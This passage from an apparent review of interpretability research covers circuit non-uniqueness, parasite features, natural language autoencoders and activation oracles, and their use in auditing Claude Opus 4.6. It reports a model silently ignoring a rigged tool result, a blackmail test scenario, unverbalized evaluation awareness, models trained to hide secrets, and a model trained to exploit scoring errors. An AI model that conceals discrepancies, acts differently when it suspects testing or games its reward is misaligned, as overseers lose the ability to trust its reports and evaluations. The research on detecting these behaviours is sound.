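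Lin and Liu also report that none of 30 papers in a larger audit had a dedicated section. That audit is much weaker evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen such a section in the main text. Disclosure would warn readers that there may be more than one valid explanation, but it would not reduce the number for the XOR network.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

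How simple a formula is depends on which operations it can use. With only AND, OR and NOT, the first XOR formula uses four operations and the second uses five. If "not both" and "the first but not the second" also count as single operations, each formula uses three. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

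Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, offer a more careful version. They first require an explanation to match the model to within a chosen error, then look for the one with the shortest total description. The total has two parts: the cost of describing the model's components and how they connect, and the cost of explaining those components to a person. Their parsimony criterion says that restructuring a model into a shorter form improves the explanation only if

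saving in description ≥ added cost of interpretation

If a new breakdown saves 20 bits but its components take 30 more bits to explain, the full explanation is 10 bits longer. Gauderis and colleagues accept that a concise description may not be easy to understand. They prove that shortening the description always helps if the coding scheme gives shorter codes to whatever is easier to interpret, but someone still has to work out what is easier.

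XOR is a difficult case for this approach because its whole truth table takes only four bits, 0110. Splitting it into three gates requires three such tables, or 12 bits, plus the connections. The shortest description is therefore the single truth table, which gives no information about what happens inside the network. Breaking a model into parts can save space only when its function is complicated enough.

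### Accepting any explanation that predicts and controls

A pragmatist could accept all 85 circuits, since their outputs match on all four possible inputs. Each of the 159 placements also shows how to change the output by changing certain neurons. The choice matters only for questions the tests did not cover, such as what would happen if an engineer removed a neuron, because different circuits may give different predictions.

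*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that control can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a layer holds two numbers. The first is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", and later layers ignore it. The second is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and determines whether the model writes "is" or "are". "The man" therefore gives (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1), and both lead to "is".

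Now suppose a researcher swaps only the part of the activation along the diagonal (1, 1). The two activations differ by (4, 0), and the diagonal part of that difference is (2, 2). Adding it to the activation for "the man" gives (0, 1), so the model writes "are". The subject's gender therefore seems to control the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it. In real language models, the team found such features in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. This direction still works for changing the verb, but it gives a false account of how the model chooses verbs.

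### Denying that the explanations conflict

Many of the XOR explanations differ less than one would expect from the counts. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in their second network, and these use only six different sets of cutoffs. Interpretations with the same cutoffs assign the same 0s and 1s to every neuron on every input, so their gates differ only on combinations that never occur. For example, one neuron can be read as an OR of two earlier neurons or as a copy of the first. The two readings differ only when the first neuron is 0 and the second is 1. This never happens, because the first is "NOT (A AND B)" and the second is "NOT (A OR B)". An intervention could create that combination, but it would put the network in a state it never enters by itself.

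The four formulas that passed the interchange test also form two pairs. Exchanging the labels 0 and 1 on the intermediate values turns one formula in a pair into the other. For instance, the first formula in this section is equivalent to NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)), and both use the same neurons. All four formulas rely on "A OR B" and "A AND B", and none checks separately for the two cases in which the answer is 1. So the researchers could agree on much of how this network computes XOR but still disagree about which neuron holds "A OR B" and whether the network computes it once or twice.

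In larger models, the evidence is mixed. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied how five Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. They ran the same circuit search on rarer and more common words and found 75 circuits. The circuits differed, but connections found only with words of one frequency also helped the models copy words of other frequencies. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most frequency groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small transformers that the researchers had trained to use two separate mechanisms.

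In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) found less agreement in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task. Mahale varied seven settings of the search, using only options from published software, and turned each circuit into the kind of statement that EU rules might require. A statement was produced for 7,561 combinations of settings. Of these statements, 48% attributed the behavior mainly to early layers and 44% mainly to late ones. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its connections.

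Mahale argues that these circuits are not interchangeable, because any two were both right or both wrong on a prompt hardly more often than chance. But the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so they explained little. The largest were right about 95% of the time and matched on 92% of prompts, compared with about 90% by chance. Their few errors therefore fell mostly on different prompts, which could happen even if they shared a mechanism. The statements about early and late layers are harder to reconcile, because even among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs led to conflicting statements about which layers mattered most.

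### From six neurons to a language model

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. But they had designed those layers to be only three neurons wide, so this count also comes from a tiny network, though one trained on more realistic data. Their other results suggest conflicting predictions for language models, which are much larger than the XOR networks but also learn many more tasks. Unstable search results, such as those for circuits in GPT-2 Small, don't establish that a language model has many valid circuits, because the search itself may be noisy.

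One exhaustive search in larger models did find a unique solution. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used interchange interventions to look for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer to the Mary and John task. In each of five models with GPT-2 Small's design, trained with different random seeds, no single head was enough, but exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs was. The original GPT-2 Small needed three heads.

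A circuit is more likely to be unique when its parts are whole heads, because GPT-2 Small has 144 heads but more than 32,000 connections between its parts. The result also depends on how often the swap must succeed. When He and colleagues raised the required success rate to 95%, some of the five models needed three heads instead of two. A unique pair of heads shows where the model carries the answer, but not which algorithm the heads use to find it.

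## Natural-language explainers checked against other methods

A circuit search returns a list of model components, and a person still has to work out what they do. Learned explainers skip that step by describing an activation in ordinary language. These descriptions are hard to check, so researchers compare them with probes, sparse autoencoders, interventions and the input text.

### From activation to text and back

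In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced an explainer that learns without labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes

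L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the verbalizer's text, and R(z) is the rebuilt activation. Both models start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h.

A plain copy of the model produces nonsense at first because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The team had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these guesses from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the guesses. In the main stage of training, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and gets more reward for those that let the reconstructor recover the activation more accurately. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing style from changing much.

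The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always returning the average activation and 1 if its reconstruction is perfect. For three Claude models, the final value was between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Why false sentences survive training

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that accurate reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. Suppose a verbalizer for the credit model writes "a wealthy applicant" when it receives the refused applicant's activation, (1, 1, 1, 1), and "an applicant in debt" when it receives (0, 0, 0, 0). A reconstructor trained alongside it can learn to turn each phrase back into the right activation, which gives zero error even though both descriptions are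 false.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an experiment in which researchers started an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B from guesses by Claude, but asked Claude for false guesses instead of sincere ones. After training, the autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, against 70% for one with a normal start, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible given the text. One likely reason for the similar scores is that even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each guess, which covers that word, reached 67%.

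The objective also fails to reward some true statements. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that the lowest average error any reconstructor can reach for a given text is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that lead to that text. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). Without a description, μ is zero and the error is 2. The true statement "the second number is zero" rules out two of the four, but the other two also average to zero, so the error stays at 2. The verbalizer gains nothing by including it.

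Natural language autoencoders often invent content in their explanations. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% about specific details, according to figures from Anthropic's study quoted in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. Lek and colleagues tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the autoencoders' claims. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

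These explanations are still informative. A language model that read only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. An "unsupported" statement can also be true, since a correct statement about what the model expects to come next may have no support in the text before it.

It isn't clear whether longer training leads explainers to make more false or unsupported claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three smaller models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The studies used different models and different judges, and either could explain the difference.

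Training can also target false claims directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones at the end of training, which made the explanations substantially more accurate. Doing this throughout training made the explanations vague. This method only works for claims that a judge can check against the text, but auditors mostly want to know about the model's unspoken reasoning.

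The reconstructor has not been shown to reliably detect individual false claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to judge single claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether the reconstructor of one released autoencoder could detect false claims. The reconstructor ranked the right explanation above one written for another conversation in all 320 comparisons. But it ranked the original explanation above a copy with one claim falsified only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hardly distinguishable from chance. The originals may also have contained false claims, so the test shows only whether the reconstructor detects an additional one.

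### What other methods showed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the autoencoder while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Because the autoencoder's explanations can contain invented details, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading them for recurring themes and then checking those themes with other methods.

In one case, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had gone back to that answer. They also contained references to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer.

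The team checked this with an attribution graph. Latents for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, and its answer drew more on the early result than on the tool's output. This supports the account of where 491 came from. It doesn't bear on the references to deception, because a graph of latents for numbers can't show whether the model meant to mislead anyone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take those references to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. They base this reading on where the references appeared, not on a second method.

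In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian well before the first plausible clue in the message, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne". The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. These examples are good evidence about the cause, but weaker evidence that the model believed the user was Russian, because training on them could link certain prompts to Russian answers without any such belief.

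The most important case for safety was one in which the model seemed to recognize that it was being tested. In the scenario, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. It declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one of the natural-language explanations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

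Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the team checked whether the explanations changed when the belief should have changed. They took explanations for 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if a grader found a sign of awareness in any of them.

- *Tests and real use.* More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. Only 2 of 50 real coding sessions counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.
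- *Steering.* The team added a direction to the model's activations that it had found by comparing a prompt about being tested with a similar prompt that wasn't. This raised the measure on all six evaluations it tried, and subtracting the direction lowered it.
- *Realistic rewrites.* Rewording the prompts to look more like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within noise.

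Šekrst and Geld object that these results show only that the model represents some difference between tests and real use. Artificial wording or exam-style formatting would produce the same pattern. The steering results partly address this objection because the steering direction came from prompts about testing, but a model can represent the topic of testing without believing it is being tested.

On the blackmail scenario itself, the explanations showed awareness less often than the model's written reasoning did. The measure covered only fifty tokens out of several thousand, so it could easily miss a short remark showing awareness. But even the explanations for tokens right next to such remarks didn't show awareness. A low reading is therefore poor evidence that a model is unaware.

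Another check is to ask the model afterward whether it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked but spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3%, as Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) report in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. For Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.5% and 11.0%. This fits the idea that the newer model recognizes more tests than it mentions. However, the question may prompt the model to put together clues it had not noticed while answering.

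The researchers also tested explanations by editing them. As Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the explanation suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The team changed the text to describe a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. But when the team replaced the model's activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, the rhyme did not change. The same replacement worked in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. The researchers suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

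### Explainers that answer questions

Other explainers answer a researcher's questions. *LatentQA* introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, along with a method for training a language model to do it. Its training data come from prompts with known content, such as an instruction to act like a pirate.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added yes-or-no classification questions and prediction of nearby words to the training data, for about a million examples in total. They tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models give hints about a word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. On models that follow a concealed instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. Both earlier methods were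 based on the logit lens, which reads an activation as if it were the model's prediction of the next word. The oracle also beat SAEs, the best earlier tool for working out which gender a model assumes its user to be.

An oracle trained only on LatentQA's data scored within the margin of error of the best earlier methods on all three tasks, but it was less stable. On the gender task, it scored 91% with the best learning rate and 65% with the next best.

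The secrets give these tests a known right answer, which an ordinary audit lacks. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrong and give an answer even when they have little evidence. A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" may answer yes just because yes is plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the autoencoder's mention of Russian is stronger evidence because the autoencoder receives no such hint. When they trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift scores by 10%.

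### Does a description go beyond the input?

An explainer can also succeed by text inversion, which means guessing the input and answering from that guess. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for this by comparing explainers with a copy of the same model that saw only the text, using questions such as which currency a country uses.

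| What the answering model received | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 64% | 68% |
| Activations, after LatentQA training | 64% | 61% |
| One activation, without training | 38% | 27% |

The explainers did no better than a reader of the text, so their success on these questions can't show that they describe the model. In a second control, the researchers trained a separate Llama model to recover the input from the activations, then had an ordinary Llama model answer the questions from the recovered text. This method also averaged 64%.

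For a third control, Li and colleagues trained the model under study on biographies of invented people that gave their favorite foods, sports and other attributes. They then gave it questions about those people and passed its activations to an explainer that had not been trained on the biographies. The explainer got every answer wrong. After they trained it on such biographies, it averaged 24% across the six attributes, about the same as a logistic probe at 25%. But it averaged 27% when given activations from a model that had not been trained on the biographies, and those activations held no information about the invented people. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would account for at least 10 points of this, and the explainer's own knowledge may account for much of the rest.

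Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the biography test, which used real foods and sports. On open models, the fully trained oracle averaged about 14%, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy of the model. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle reached 35%. They add that the oracle may score low because the activations contain little for it to find. Their evidence is that the models under study answered open-ended questions about these people well but were near chance on yes-or-no versions.

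*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers for four ordinary models, unchanged, to copies of those models trained to hide a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The explanations named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The word never appears in the model's answers, so a verbalizer could not produce it just by recovering the text, though a good guesser might infer it from hints there.

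Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that is in the text but the model can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or a writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, it did better when given explanations of a few of its own activations than when given the text. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better. In this experiment, the explainer revealed information that the smaller model had failed to report, but a stronger model could have found it without access to activations.

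Predicting what a model will do is a harder test. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave a language model a transcript and asked how likely it was that a claim about the effect of changing the prompt was true. In some runs, the language model could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an autoencoder or a third tool that reads activations. Bazzani and Mossing report that it did no better with the tools than with the transcript alone.

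### Three methods on the same activations

Donnelly and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training Qwen3.5-27B to show visibly when it recognized a test. The model learned to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it did so, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. Telling the model that it was not being tested cut the rate of the symbol to less than 1% on every dataset they checked.

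They then tried to predict whether a response would contain the symbol, using activations from just before the model began to reason. They used ten linear probes, an activation oracle and the Jacobian Lens, which averages the slopes of the later layers to estimate which words an activation makes more likely. They built all three methods on the original Qwen model, so none could learn the meaning of the symbol. The scores below are for the best version of each method, chosen after the fact. Each score is the probability that the method ranks a response with the symbol above one without it, where 0.5 is chance.

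| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning problems | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The last two sets contain prompts for studying test awareness. No method was reliable, and the methods failed on different prompts. The probe worked on ordinary chats, where the oracle hardly beat chance. The oracle did best on EvalAwareBench, but the probe was at chance there. The reasoning problems are a poor test of the methods because the first word of the prompt predicts the symbol with a score of 0.97.

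The oracle's training may not have added much. Without it, the same setup had a median score of 0.36. A score below 0.5 means the ranking is backwards, and reversing it would give 0.64, about the same as the oracle. In the researchers' own comparison, which used the untrained copy's best setting, the copy scored 0.58.

One probe could be used to change a behavior but not to detect it. Its median score was 0.49, no better than chance. Yet when the researchers steered the model along the probe's direction toward testing, the share of ordinary chats with the symbol rose from 15% to 38%, and steering away from testing cut it to 1%. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a measure identifies which individual prompts a model takes for tests.

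The symbol appeared mostly on exam-style questions. It was much rarer on safety tests unless they were labeled as evaluations in the prompt, so these results may not apply to awareness in situations like the blackmail scenario. The comparison also did not include an autoencoder.

### How independent are the explainers?

An explainer that starts as a copy of the model it describes also starts with that model's knowledge. This matters for another result from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in how training scores its answers. The model had learned about these errors from documents about an invented Oxford study. The autoencoder's explanations sometimes named the study. An SAE trained on general text had latents for some of the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the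 idea of exploiting scoring errors.

The autoencoder seems to have found something that the SAE missed. But the autoencoder started as a copy of the altered model, so the information about the study could have come from the verbalizer's weights. Explanations from autoencoders trained at a later layer still mentioned particular habits but not the scoring errors behind them, which suggests that the activation matters as well. Information from the weights would be just as useful to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but it would not show that the model's activations represented the study when it wrote the recipe.

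Researchers can reduce this risk by training an explainer on the original model and applying it to the altered one, as in the secret-word tests, so that the explainer has no special knowledge of the secret. Training on the altered model can also cause the opposite problem. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on activations from word-hiding models have blind spots for specific concepts.

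Even with that precaution, an autoencoder and an oracle built from the same model share its knowledge and its tendencies in phrasing. In Anthropic's work, Claude models also generated the initial guesses used to start the training and judged whether the claims were true. Agreement between such closely related methods is weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent methods, as the earlier calculation on shared errors showed.

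SAEs and attribution graphs do not depend on a language model's guess about what an activation means, at least until someone labels the latents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE latents generally supported the explanations, but the latents tend to capture broad concepts, so they can't confirm the more specific claims. The audit's most independent check was the search through the training data, which used no activations and could easily have found no mismatched translations.
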